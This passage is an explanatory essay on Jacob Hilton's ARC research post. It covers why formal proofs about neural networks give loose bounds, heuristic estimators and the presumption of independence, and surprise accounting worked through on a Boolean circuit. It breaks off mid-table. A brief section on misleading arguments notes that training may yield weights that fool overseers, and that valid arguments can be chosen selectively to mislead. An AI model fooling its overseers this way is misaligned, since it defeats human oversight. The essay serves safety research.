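# Jacob Hilton's "Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting"

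## The formal proofs the post starts from, and why Hilton thinks they will not scale

Jacob Hilton's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) is a research post about how to establish, by mathematical reasoning, that an AI system will not behave dangerously. Hilton wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation. It appeared on 25 June 2024 on ARC's website and on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. Hilton describes ARC's research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. He argues that provable guarantees about large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, and that a looser kind of mathematical argument, the heuristic explanation, should replace them. Someone giving a heuristic explanation assumes that the network has no hidden structure, and revises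 the estimate when somebody points some out. Hilton also claims that such explanations can be graded in bits, by a method called surprise accounting.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. It turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a list of numbers, combines these with the weights through many steps of multiplication and addition, and reads the output off the result. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the outputs on example data, so developers end up with a system that works but don't know how it works. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out how it computes its outputs. Formal verification, an older field, means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property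 for every input that the statement covers.

The usual way to check a network is to run it on many sample inputs and look at the outputs. This works badly for rare failures. If a network does something dangerous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a one in a thousand chance of finding a case, while a service that handles billions of requests will run into the failure before long. Testers may also never have thought to sample the kind of input that causes the failure. A proof would cover those inputs too, and ARC hopes that someone who understood the inside of a network well enough could verify its behaviour in situations nobody foresaw.

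### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests on a small scale whether understanding a network helps people prove things about it. The work received funding from ARC, which released Hilton's post alongside the paper. The researchers trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and name the largest. Each network has a single layer and, adding up the entries in its matrices, 8,320 weights. Each training run started from a different random seed and used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all inputs.

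A transformer moves information between the positions of its input by a mechanism called attention. At the last position, which produces the answer, the network computes a score for each of the four numbers, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and blends information from the four positions in those proportions. Gross and colleagues found that the score depends almost entirely on the size of the number. Increasing a number by one multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so at that rate a number gets over 200,000 times as much attention as one that is ten smaller. The network then copies whatever it attended to into its output, which has the effect of picking out the maximum. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers deleted the component of the score that depends on position, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The copying is unreliable for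 numbers below about 7, but only slightly more than one sequence in ten thousand consists entirely of numbers that small.

The statement to prove has the form "this network's accuracy over all inputs is at least *b*". Each proof consists of a general argument and a computation. The argument, which a person writes once, establishes that a certain calculation on the weights of any network of this design yields a number no higher than its true accuracy. The computation applies that calculation to one particular set of weights. Because the computation is by far the longer part, the researchers measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in it. Tightness is *b* divided by the true accuracy. A ratio near 1 means a tight bound, and a ratio near zero means a bound that is true but worthless. (The researchers left one gap for later work, the difference between exact numbers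 and the rounded ones that computers use.)

They devised 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. Four of these give a good idea of the range:

| Proof | What it avoids | Accuracy proved (average) | Operations (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | running every input | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | looping over triples of numbers | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
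| Quadratic in the attention part | also multiplying out the attention matrices | 0.316 | 2²¹ |

Brute force means running the network on every possible input and counting the right answers. This gives an exact bound and requires no understanding of the network, but the number of operations grows more than 64-fold with each number added to the sequence. For a network that finds the largest of twenty numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

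The cubic proof is so named because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the range of numbers, here 64. Because of how attention works, if the network answers correctly on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last, and one other), it also answers correctly on every sequence that can be mixed from them. The proof therefore checks only the simple sequences, taking the least favourable order each time. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. The same strategy also works on longer sequences. For the twenty-number task, where brute force is hopeless, it proved an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

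To get below cubic cost, the researchers bounded each contribution to the output separately, at its own worst value, and added up the results. The worst values of different contributions may belong to different inputs, in which case the sum describes a situation that cannot occur. The proof becomes another 16 times shorter, and the bound drops by 25 points. Understanding the model reduces this loss. Where a contribution hardly varies with one of the numbers, the researchers can replace it by its average and take the worst case only over the small deviations. Without this trick, the sub-cubic proof gives a bound of 0.349 at about the same length.

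Hilton finds part of this encouraging, because it clearly demonstrates in a neural network what mathematicians often feel, that a shorter proof offers more insight. The researchers measured this insight by the number of free parameters that a proof leaves to enumeration, which falls from about 2³⁰ for brute force to 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof. But Hilton thinks it is unrealistic to hope that enough understanding would let somebody prove complex properties of very large networks, because "the notion of proof is too strict".

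### Why the bounds come loose

The parts of a network interact in many ways that have nothing to do with how it arrives at its answers. A proof has to include each of these incidental interactions as an error term and assume its worst possible value, whereas an explanation can leave them out.

Gross and colleagues work through an example that shows how much this matters. The attention scores in their network come from a product of four matrices. Removing the one or two simple patterns that account for most of each matrix's effect leaves what looks like noise. The product of the four remainders is small. In the network the researchers studied most closely, it changes the difference between two attention scores by less than 1.85, while the scores for neighbouring numbers are about 7 apart. But a shorter proof has to skip multiplying the matrices. If it uses only the largest singular value of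 each matrix (the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector), it has to allow for an error of 43, about six times the gap between neighbouring numbers. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, takes less computation but raises the allowance to 2,732. The scores for 0 and 63 are only about 440 apart, so the proof then no longer guarantees anything about which number gets the attention.

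The researchers then found a method that lowers the figure to 97 without multiplying the matrices. This is a large improvement, but 97 is still more than fifty times the real error. The last row of the table gives the resulting guarantee, which is 32% accuracy for networks that are right 99.9% of the time.

The errors also compound, because every matrix in the product has its own allowance for the worst case and these allowances multiply. In the example above, using the singular values of the four matrices separately gives a bound four times looser than using the singular value of their product (43 against 10.7). If each layer of a deep network added a factor of four, ten layers would add a factor of about a million. The factor in a real network may be quite different, but the allowances would still multiply. In discussing their own results, Gross and colleagues name "compounding structureless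 errors" as a key obstacle to compact proofs. They speculate that in many cases there is no short, humanly readable account of why noise does not build up from layer to layer. As a possible solution, they suggest guarantees for the typical case instead of the worst one. This is close to Hilton's proposal to approximate the errors instead of bounding them.

One could try to prove that the noise really is just noise, so that the errors do not line up, but Hilton argues that a lack of structure is in general very hard to prove. The post gives examples from several fields. The digits of π look random, each turning up a tenth of the time. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. This holds for every number anyone has tried, and natural generalisations of the problem are undecidable,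 meaning that no algorithm can settle all cases. Cryptographic hash functions scramble data into strings that look random. A gas released in one corner of a room spreads through all of it. People believe each of these statements because they see no reason to expect a pattern that would make it false, but a proof would have to rule out every such pattern. Experts considered such proofs out of reach when Hilton wrote.

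Hilton's point would still hold even if somebody proved every statement on the list. A theorem about π concerns one object that mathematicians have studied for centuries. But a large network contains a vast number of separate accidents of this kind, all particular to its weights, and each training run produces a new set.

### How far a toy model carries the argument

The experiment establishes that one can reason formally about a trained network with far less computation than trying every input would take. The trade-off between length and tightness is also well supported, since it appears across the 151 networks and in 604 more that the researchers trained on longer sequences or a wider range of numbers.

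For large networks the evidence is indirect. The test network has only one layer and lacks the MLP blocks that hold many of the weights in ordinary language models. Its task also has an exact definition. Gross and colleagues can prove bounds on anything that has a formal specification, but "does not behave dangerously" is much harder to specify than "the largest of four numbers". These simplifications make proving easier, so it is a bad sign for proofs that the bounds are loose even here. But the experiment cannot show that the bounds had to be this loose. The best of the 102 strategies are only the best that one team found, and a single good idea can make a large difference, as the improvement from 2,732 to 97 shows.

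Hilton also disagrees with Gross and colleagues about what loose bounds mean. They treat a poor bound mainly as a sign of gaps in understanding, and expect bounds to improve as interpretability matures, though they acknowledge that nobody knows whether interpretability itself will scale. Hilton thinks that, to a large extent, there is nothing to understand about the leftover part of a network. The data from Gross and colleagues give some support to both views. The averaging trick doubled the sub-cubic bound by using a real regularity in the network, and among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter where the simplified picture of attention was more accurate. But the four leftover matrices show no pattern that anyone could use. It seems likely that a large network contains plenty of both usable regularities and parts with no usable pattern, so the case against proofs depends on how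 much there is of the latter.

Hilton also takes the network as given. A developer could instead try to train a network so that proofs about it give tight bounds. Researchers have done this for local robustness, a modest property which means that small changes to an input do not change the output. The post does not consider whether the same approach could work for the broader properties that matter for safety.

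### Proofs written by AI

Writing formal proofs takes much less labour than it did in 2024. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, in a project with the firm Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, the first two names on the paper about compact proofs, also co-wrote the Anthropic report. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they rule out only crashes and memory errors at 239 specified entry points, for inputs under 64 MB and within a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

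Other results support this. At Google, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove, in about 6.5 million lines, security properties of the code behind the messaging protocol Signal. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that language models suit this kind of work because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof, so the model's mistakes along the way do no harm.

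Hilton's objection to formal verification is that the bounds are loose, whoever writes the proof, so all this answers a different objection. Ordinary software is also much easier to verify. Programmers build it out of parts, usually with some reason in mind why each part works, and a prover can retrace those reasons. The noise in a weight matrix has no such reasons behind it, so an AI system trying to bound it must, like Gross and colleagues, either multiply everything out or accept a worse guarantee. There are also other grounds for doubting proof as a route to AI safety. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk from October 2024, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) welcomed the method as one among several but objected that many papers promise too much for it.

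Automated labour could still help indirectly. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. A team with AI provers could try millions and might find short, tight proofs that people would have missed, but only if such proofs exist. Hilton gives good reasons to expect that they mostly do not exist for large networks, but this remains a judgement, and proving it would mean proving another absence of structure.

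## Heuristic explanations: assuming no structure until some is found

A heuristic explanation is a best guess about some quantity, deduced from the structure people have pointed out and the assumption that there is no more. In the post for ARC, Hilton also calls it a heuristic argument. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives an estimate of 1/10 for the share that are zeros. Such reasoning is defeasible, meaning that it is open to revision if somebody later finds more structure, such as a pattern in the digits.

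A proof establishes nothing until it is complete, and after that no discovery can overturn it. Sampling, such as counting the zeros among the first million digits, would also give about 1/10, but only by assuming that the unexamined digits resemble the others. A heuristic explanation instead gives a reason why the answer should be 1/10.

### Twin primes and the presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) traces a wide range of such estimates to a single rule. Let X and Y be two uncertain quantities with average values E[X] and E[Y]. The average of their product, E[XY], depends on how the two are related, which is often unknown. The rule is to estimate E[XY] as E[X] × E[Y], which is correct if they are unrelated, until somebody finds a connection. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. Mathematicians have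 long reasoned this way, and the paper credits Terence Tao with stating the rule in essentially this form in 2012.

The main example is the twin prime conjecture, the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 17 and 19 do. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and so is the number 2 above it. If these two events are independent, both numbers are prime with probability about 1/ln²N, so there should be about N/ln²N twin prime pairs below N. This number grows without limit as N increases. If different pairs are also independent, there are infinitely many twin prime pairs with probability 1.

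The two events are related, and accounting for this improves the estimate. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But 3 divides x + 2 for half of all primes x rather than a third, which multiplies the chance by 3/4. The corresponding factor for 5 is 15/16, and so on for every larger prime. Together these raise the estimate by about 30%. For N equal to one billion, the simple formula gives 2.3 million pairs and the corrected one 3.1 million. Primes are also more common among smaller numbers, and allowing for this gives 3.425 million, which is within 0.03% of the actual count.

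Proofs have come nowhere near this. Despite a lot of progress, the conjecture, which requires a gap of 2, is still open. 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the history. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie less than 70 million apart, and other mathematicians soon reduced the bound to 246. The bound stayed there for twelve years. Then, between 31 August and 3 September 2026, Julia Stadlmann of Oxford reduced it to 240, the start-up Axiom used AI to reach 212, and OpenAI's GPT-6 reached 186.

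### Wrong with probability 1

Christiano and colleagues then apply the same reasoning to pairs of neighbouring numbers, x and x + 1. Each number is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so there should again be about N/ln²N prime pairs, and infinitely many with probability 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, and 2 is the only even prime, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

The probability of 1 was wrong because it covered only one kind of uncertainty. We would expect about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, and finding none or three would not be very surprising. The estimate allows for this chance variation but not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection, and the authors say so explicitly. Similarly, a heuristic estimate that a network will fail once in a trillion uses is the failure rate to expect if the network has no structure beyond what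 is already known.

### The same data, read in two ways

Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, but multiplying probabilities can distinguish them in a few lines. For example, Christiano and colleagues ask whether some 256-bit input makes the hash function SHA-256 output 256 zeros. If the output bits are unbiased and independent, each input does so with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the chance that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs works is about 63%.

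ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the organisation's agenda, gives an example where the two methods reach different answers from the same data. The problem is to estimate whether numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Each number scores +1 for even and −1 for odd, and the methods estimate the average score. If the scores of 1,000 checked numbers add up to 40, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. The heuristic method assumes that each unchecked number is as likely to score +1 as −1, so the unchecked numbers add nothing to the expected total and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

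The true average is very close to zero, so the second answer is much better. It assumes that the scores balance out in the long run and that they are unrelated to each other. When ARC published the example, mathematicians had proved only the first assumption. The second, as far as it concerns the size of the total, follows from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed. Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude's help in November 2026 (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), so the default assumption turned out to be right in this case.

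### A program that weighs arguments

A proof verifier takes a statement and a claimed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "no verdict". Christiano and colleagues want an equivalent for heuristic arguments, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a statement and a set of arguments, and always returns a probability, even when the set is empty. If the question is about a quantity, it returns an expected value. It has to accept a set of arguments because no single one is final. One person may find a reason to raise the estimate and another a reason to lower it, and the estimator must combine them.

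The paper names six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and likewise for multiples.
- Proofs count as arguments. Given a proof that a quantity is not negative, the program never returns a negative estimate for it.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating arguments or changing their order makes no difference.
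- If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

In 2022 the authors knew of no estimator that has all six properties, though they sound undemanding. One obvious candidate takes the midpoint between the tightest upper and lower bounds that anyone has proved. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are too complicated to prove anything more about them. This estimator gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B). Exactly one of these four products equals 1, so they add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2. A good estimator would give 1/4 for each.

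The authors' best attempt, an algorithm for logical circuits, let people specify which correlations it should track, but it often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1. According to the *Mike's-Eye View*, ARC still had no good general way to write down the structure that somebody points out four years later. Researchers therefore still construct and judge heuristic explanations case by case. This is a disadvantage compared with proof, where a machine can determine whether an argument is valid.

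### From primes to networks

Hilton argues that people who study networks already reason this way. In an image recognition network, for example, researchers found a neuron that responds to curves, an "early curve detector", and another in a later layer, a "late curve detector". A five-by-five grid of weights connects the two, and researchers can use these weights to explain how the early neuron helps activate the later one.

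This would not work as a proof, because the later neuron also receives signals from many others. One of them might be an "anti-early curve detector" that cancels the first neuron's contribution, and a proof would have to rule that out. Researchers usually just assume that there is no such neuron unless somebody has found one, which again applies the presumption of independence, this time to the rest of the network. Hilton considers this reasonable.

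The same default can replace the worst-case allowances that made the proofs in the max-of-four experiment so loose. Suppose an error is the sum of 10,000 contributions, each +1 or −1. Someone writing a proof who can't rule out that they all have the same sign must allow for a total of 10,000. If the signs are unrelated, the total will typically be around 100.

Gabriel Wu tried this on the max-of-four network while visiting ARC, in a draft called "max_of_k Heuristic Estimator". According to Hilton, the draft very roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates come much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds do. This is what one would hope for if most of the leftover interactions are noise. But the true accuracy was already known, because the network is small enough to run on every input. Nobody could check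 an estimate for a large network that way, especially not an estimate of failures too rare to show up in tests.

### Misleading people with valid arguments

More information does not always improve a heuristic estimate, as a simple example from Christiano and colleagues shows. If A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. But if B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the valid proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

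Here that was bad luck, but somebody could also do it on purpose. If half of a hundred such numbers are +1 and half are −1, a person who reveals only the positive ones, with a correct proof for each, moves the estimate of their sum from the true value of 0 to 50. The authors expect that people who look for misleading arguments will usually find some, however good the estimator is. Proofs do not have this problem, because no selection of valid proofs can establish something false.

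This is a serious matter for AI safety because, unlike the primes, which do not depend on what anyone wants to believe about them, a network's weights are adjusted in training until its behaviour looks good to the people in charge. The *Mike's-Eye View* raises the possibility that the weights will end up fooling those people. It therefore recommends breaking a network into parts that are simple and unable to work together towards a bad result.

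Hilton's answer to selective arguments is to look for structure thoroughly enough that the conclusion becomes robust. Christiano and colleagues formalize a similar aim. For a well-understood question, there should be an argument that keeps the estimate close to the right value whatever arguments are added later, even ones chosen to mislead. One way to achieve this might be to have opponents search for arguments in both directions until neither can move the estimate further, but nobody has shown that this process would converge in general. With a hundred numbers, one can check them all, but in a large network it is hard to see how anyone would know that the search was complete.

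### Whether surprising facts always have a reason

A thorough search helps only if there is structure to find, and ARC assumes there is. Under its no-coincidence principle, whenever something happens that would be very unlikely according to a heuristic argument, there is a structural reason for it. For example, if there were only finitely many twin primes, there would have to be an explanation.

Number theory offers some support. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in the field and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without formal rules it is hard to tell how easily one could also argue for false conclusions.

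David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts the principle and thinks the Hadamard conjecture may be a counterexample. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi and colleagues at ARC looked for a simple argument for it and found none.

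On its own, the presumption of independence even suggests that Hadamard matrices of size 16 or more are unlikely to exist. There are 2²⁵⁶ ways to fill a grid of size 16, which has 120 pairs of rows. A random pair agrees in exactly half of its positions with probability about 0.196. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of this size would be about one sixty-millionth, and even less for larger sizes. But Hadamard matrices of size 16 do exist. Arranging four copies of a Hadamard matrix in a square, with the signs reversed in one copy, makes a Hadamard matrix of twice the size, so there is one for every power of two. Other constructions cover many more sizes, but no known construction covers every multiple of four.

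Recent progress has consisted of new matrices, which cannot settle a claim about infinitely many sizes. The blog post *new hadamard matrices* objects that the matrices came with no explanation of how they were found. Anyone can verify such a matrix by comparing its rows, but that gives no reason to expect that one exists at the next size.

ARC replies in the *Mike's-Eye View* that heuristic arguments can fail, but that a more sophisticated argument will then explain the failure. The examples of neighbouring primes and Hadamard matrices whose size is a power of two fit this claim. The general claim is hard to test, because a failed search never shows that there was nothing to find. The post says that ARC's researchers do not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate, and it calls continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag".

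A reason may also exist but be impossible to find in practice. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so well that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If the structure in a network's weights were hidden that well, studying them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to follow the training process and record structure as it forms, but this would help little with a network somebody else has already trained.

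## Surprise accounting, worked through on a Boolean circuit

In ARC's post, Hilton proposes surprise accounting to tell good heuristic explanations from bad ones. The method adds up how surprising a fact still is given the explanation and how surprising the explanation itself is.

Surprise has an exact meaning here. If an event has probability *p*, its surprise is log₂(1/*p*), measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, a die showing a four has about 2.6 bits, and a certain event has none. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their surprises add up, and ten heads in a row come to 10 bits. The score of an explanation is:

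Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation

A lower total is better. The first term counts the things that had to be true of the object, for no apparent reason, for the explanation to fit. Hilton clarified in a comment that a check adds nothing to this term if its result follows from an earlier part of the explanation. The second term measures how unlikely the phenomenon would still seem to someone who knew the explanation.

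Hilton compares the two terms of total surprise to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. Both terms are in bits, so they can be added, whereas proof length and tightness are in different units, with no obvious way to trade one against the other.

### Four explanations of one circuit

Hilton's example is a Boolean circuit, which computes with the values TRUE and FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one of them is, and a NOT reverses a single value. The circuit has two halves, which take the same 8 inputs. In each half, four gates take two inputs each, two more gates combine the four results, and a seventh combines those two. A fifteenth gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Some of the wires also have a NOT. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of inputs, even though its arrangement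 looks random.

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without any explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin flip, so 256 TRUEs have a total surprise of 256 bits. A brute-force proof would also have to check 256 cases.

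It takes 1 bit to specify that the final gate is an OR and not an AND. Two unrelated random signals are both FALSE a quarter of the time, so an OR gate outputs TRUE with probability 0.75. The surprise of each output falls to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, which makes 106.25 bits for all 256 outputs. Adding the 1 bit for the explanation gives 107.25 bits, less than half the previous total. This explanation is still far from a proof, since it would lead one to expect about 64 FALSE outputs.

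The next explanation concerns the NOTs. Every wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In each pair at the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In every other pair, either both wires have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs (8 at the inputs, then 4, then 2, then the pair that enters the final gate), so this explanation adds another 15 bits.

Counterpart signals therefore start out as exact opposites. Their correlation, the share of cases in which they agree minus the share in which they disagree, is −1. If one gate is an AND and its counterpart an OR, their outputs are also opposites. If both gates are of the same type, their outputs agree half the time, so their correlation is 0. This explanation assumes nothing about the gates, so the two cases are equally likely and the average correlation is −0.5. Each further layer halves it, to −0.25 and then to −0.125 at the final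 gate.

Hilton leaves the precise argument as an exercise. If TRUE is +1 and FALSE is −1, a gate with inputs *a* and *b* outputs (*a* + *b* + *s*(1 − *ab*))/2, where *s* is +1 for an OR and −1 for an AND. Its counterpart outputs (*a′* + *b′* + *s′*(1 − *a′b′*))/2. We multiply the two outputs and average over random gates and inputs. Every term that contains *s* or *s′* averages to zero because *s* and *s′* are random and independent. The terms *ab′* and *ba′* also average to zero because their factors come from different inputs. That leaves (*aa′* + *bb′*)/4. Since *aa′* and *bb′* both average to the old correlation, the new correlation is exactly half the old one.

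The two inputs to the final gate have a correlation of −0.125, so both are FALSE with probability 0.875/4 and the output is TRUE with probability 0.78125. Including this correlation in the explanation lowers the second term by 15.08 bits and raises the first by 15 bits.

The last pattern is that each AND in the top half corresponds to an OR in the bottom half, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. De Morgan's laws state that "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", and that "not (A or B)" is the same as "(not A) and (not B)". So if two paired gates are of different types and receive opposite inputs, their outputs are also opposite. The two halves start with opposite inputs, so their signals stay opposite all the way through. Exactly one half therefore outputs TRUE, and the OR of the two is always TRUE. No surprise remains, so the total is 23 bits.

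The pattern of NOTs improved the score by less than a tenth of a bit, but the last step depends on it. This could matter in practice, because Hilton hopes that an algorithm will find explanations by gradually lowering total surprise. In this circuit, such a search would make little progress until it had found both patterns.

Anyone can check all 256 of the circuit's inputs before looking for an explanation. With a large network, people don't know in advance whether it ever does something dangerous, and that is what they want to find out. When a reader raised this problem, Hilton suggested starting from a fact that sampling can establish, such as that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, then finding the best explanation of that fact and seeing how likely a failure is according to that explanation. Someone who knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE for at least 99% of inputs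 would probably still arrive at the 23-bit explanation, which also covers the remaining 1%. Without an explanation, this weaker fact has a surprise of about 241 bits, nearly as much as the fact that the circuit always outputs TRUE.

### When to stop looking

A score of 23 bits is not enough to tell whether another explanation would score lower, but Hilton can say more because he built the circuit. He chose the 7 gates and 14 possible NOTs of the top half at random, copied that half in negated form using De Morgan's laws, and joined the two halves with an OR. The copying fixed 21 choices in the bottom half, and the type of the final gate and the relation between its two incoming wires bring the total to 23.

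ARC's post derives a stopping rule from this. If the total surprise of an explanation matches the amount of optimization that went into producing the phenomenon, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The best explanation need not be a proof. For example, if the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, Hilton would not expect to do better than treating its outputs as random.

The rule requires a measure of optimization in bits. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) suggests counting the possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, dividing by the total number of possible outcomes, and taking the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that fraction. The result is how surprised someone would be by an outcome at least that good if they thought nobody had been optimizing. By this measure, a one-in-a-million solution takes 19.9 bits of optimization. ARC's *AlgZoo*,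 a later post about small trained networks, turns the stopping rule into a definition, under which researchers fully understand a network when their explanation has no more bits of total surprise than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

The post *How to measure optimisation power* objects that it is unclear what a million random tries would be. Surprise accounting has the same difficulty, because an object is surprising only compared with others that might have occurred instead.

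### Which random circuits to compare with

A reader asked why the OR gate counts for only 1 bit. Hilton replied that the example implicitly uses a reference class, a set of randomly built circuits to compare with the actual one. Each gate is randomly an AND or an OR, and each wire into a gate randomly does or doesn't have a NOT. With 15 gates and 30 wires, that makes 45 coin flips and about 35 trillion possible circuits. The 23-bit explanation leaves 22 of the flips open, so about 4 million of these circuits fit it.

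Other reference classes would give other scores. If a gate could also be an XOR, which outputs TRUE when its inputs differ, noticing an OR would take 1.58 bits. One could also count the bits needed to specify which of the 15 gates is meant, which is almost 4. Hilton admits that the choice is "somewhat arbitrary" and that this is an obstacle to formalizing both heuristic explanations and surprise accounting. ARC was preparing a paper on the subject at the time, but Hilton said the core issue remained unresolved. He wanted to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, perhaps including "subjective" ones that do not correspond to any precise probability distribution. In a later exchange with a critic, he defended the general aim of mathematical explanations with some confidence, but described the information-theoretic version only as a promising option.

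By 2026 ARC was considering the related idea of treating an unusual object as a typical draw from some other distribution. Hilton's circuit, though rare among the 35 trillion, is typical of the circuits made by joining a random half-circuit to its negation. This describes the structure well but leaves open how many bits of surprise to count for switching from one distribution to the other, and the 2026 account calls this part of the agenda half-baked.

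### An explanation that costs 16 bits

Even if one accepts Hilton's reference class, a score below 23 bits is possible. It is enough for each signal in the top half to be always equal or always opposite to its counterpart in the bottom half, as long as the two signals that enter the final gate are opposite. The bottom half therefore does not have to be the top half with every AND and OR exchanged.

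Consider one pair of counterpart gates. If they are of different types, their outputs are opposite provided that both incoming pairs of signals are opposite. If they are of the same type, their outputs are equal provided that both incoming pairs are equal. In other words, each of the two incoming relations has to match the relation between the gates. Since the NOTs are random, each match has a probability of 1/2. The conditions add up as follows:

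- two matches for each of the 7 pairs of gates: 14 bits
- opposite signals at the final gate: 1 bit
- a final gate that is an OR: 1 bit

Any circuit that meets these conditions always outputs TRUE, so the total is 16 + 0 = 16 bits. About 537 million circuits in the class meet them, 128 times as many as fit the 23-bit explanation. Hilton exchanged the type of all 7 gates, but exchanging any other subset would have worked equally well with suitable NOTs. The 7 extra bits describe this choice, which the result does not depend on.

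The post's caveat that the construction might be "accidentally redundant in some way" covers this possibility. The stopping rule therefore still holds, since it is only a claim that there would be no reason to expect a better explanation. But 7 of the 23 bits were redundant in a circuit that one person designed on purpose. In a trained network, whose weights nobody designs, it would be much harder to tell which part of the optimization contributed to the behaviour in question.

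### One circuit in twenty

A second calculation, which counts the circuits in the reference class that always output TRUE for any reason, raises a more serious problem. The two signals at the final gate don't have to be exact opposites, as long as they are never both FALSE. Suppose, for example, that one input passes only through OR gates in both halves, apart from a NOT where it enters the bottom half. Then the top half outputs TRUE when that input is TRUE, and the bottom half outputs TRUE when it is FALSE, whatever the other seven inputs are.

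Let *q* be the chance that two counterpart signals are never both FALSE. On the wires that carry the inputs this is 1/2, because it holds exactly when one of the two has a NOT. Further along, *q* depends on the types of the two gates:

| Types of the two gates | Their outputs are never both FALSE if | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| OR and OR | at least one incoming pair is never both FALSE | 2*q* − *q*² |
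| AND and OR | both incoming pairs are never both FALSE | *q*² |
| OR and AND | both incoming pairs are never both FALSE | *q*² |
| AND and AND | (impossible) | 0 |

The two incoming pairs of signals depend on different inputs, so they can be set separately. Two OR gates are both FALSE only when all four signals are FALSE, so one safe pair is enough to prevent this. Two AND gates can always both be made FALSE, the first through its first signal and the second through its second. With one OR and one AND, the OR needs two FALSE signals and the AND only one, so one unsafe pair is enough to make both outputs FALSE. Random NOTs on the later wires do not change *q*, because the class is symmetric between TRUE and FALSE.

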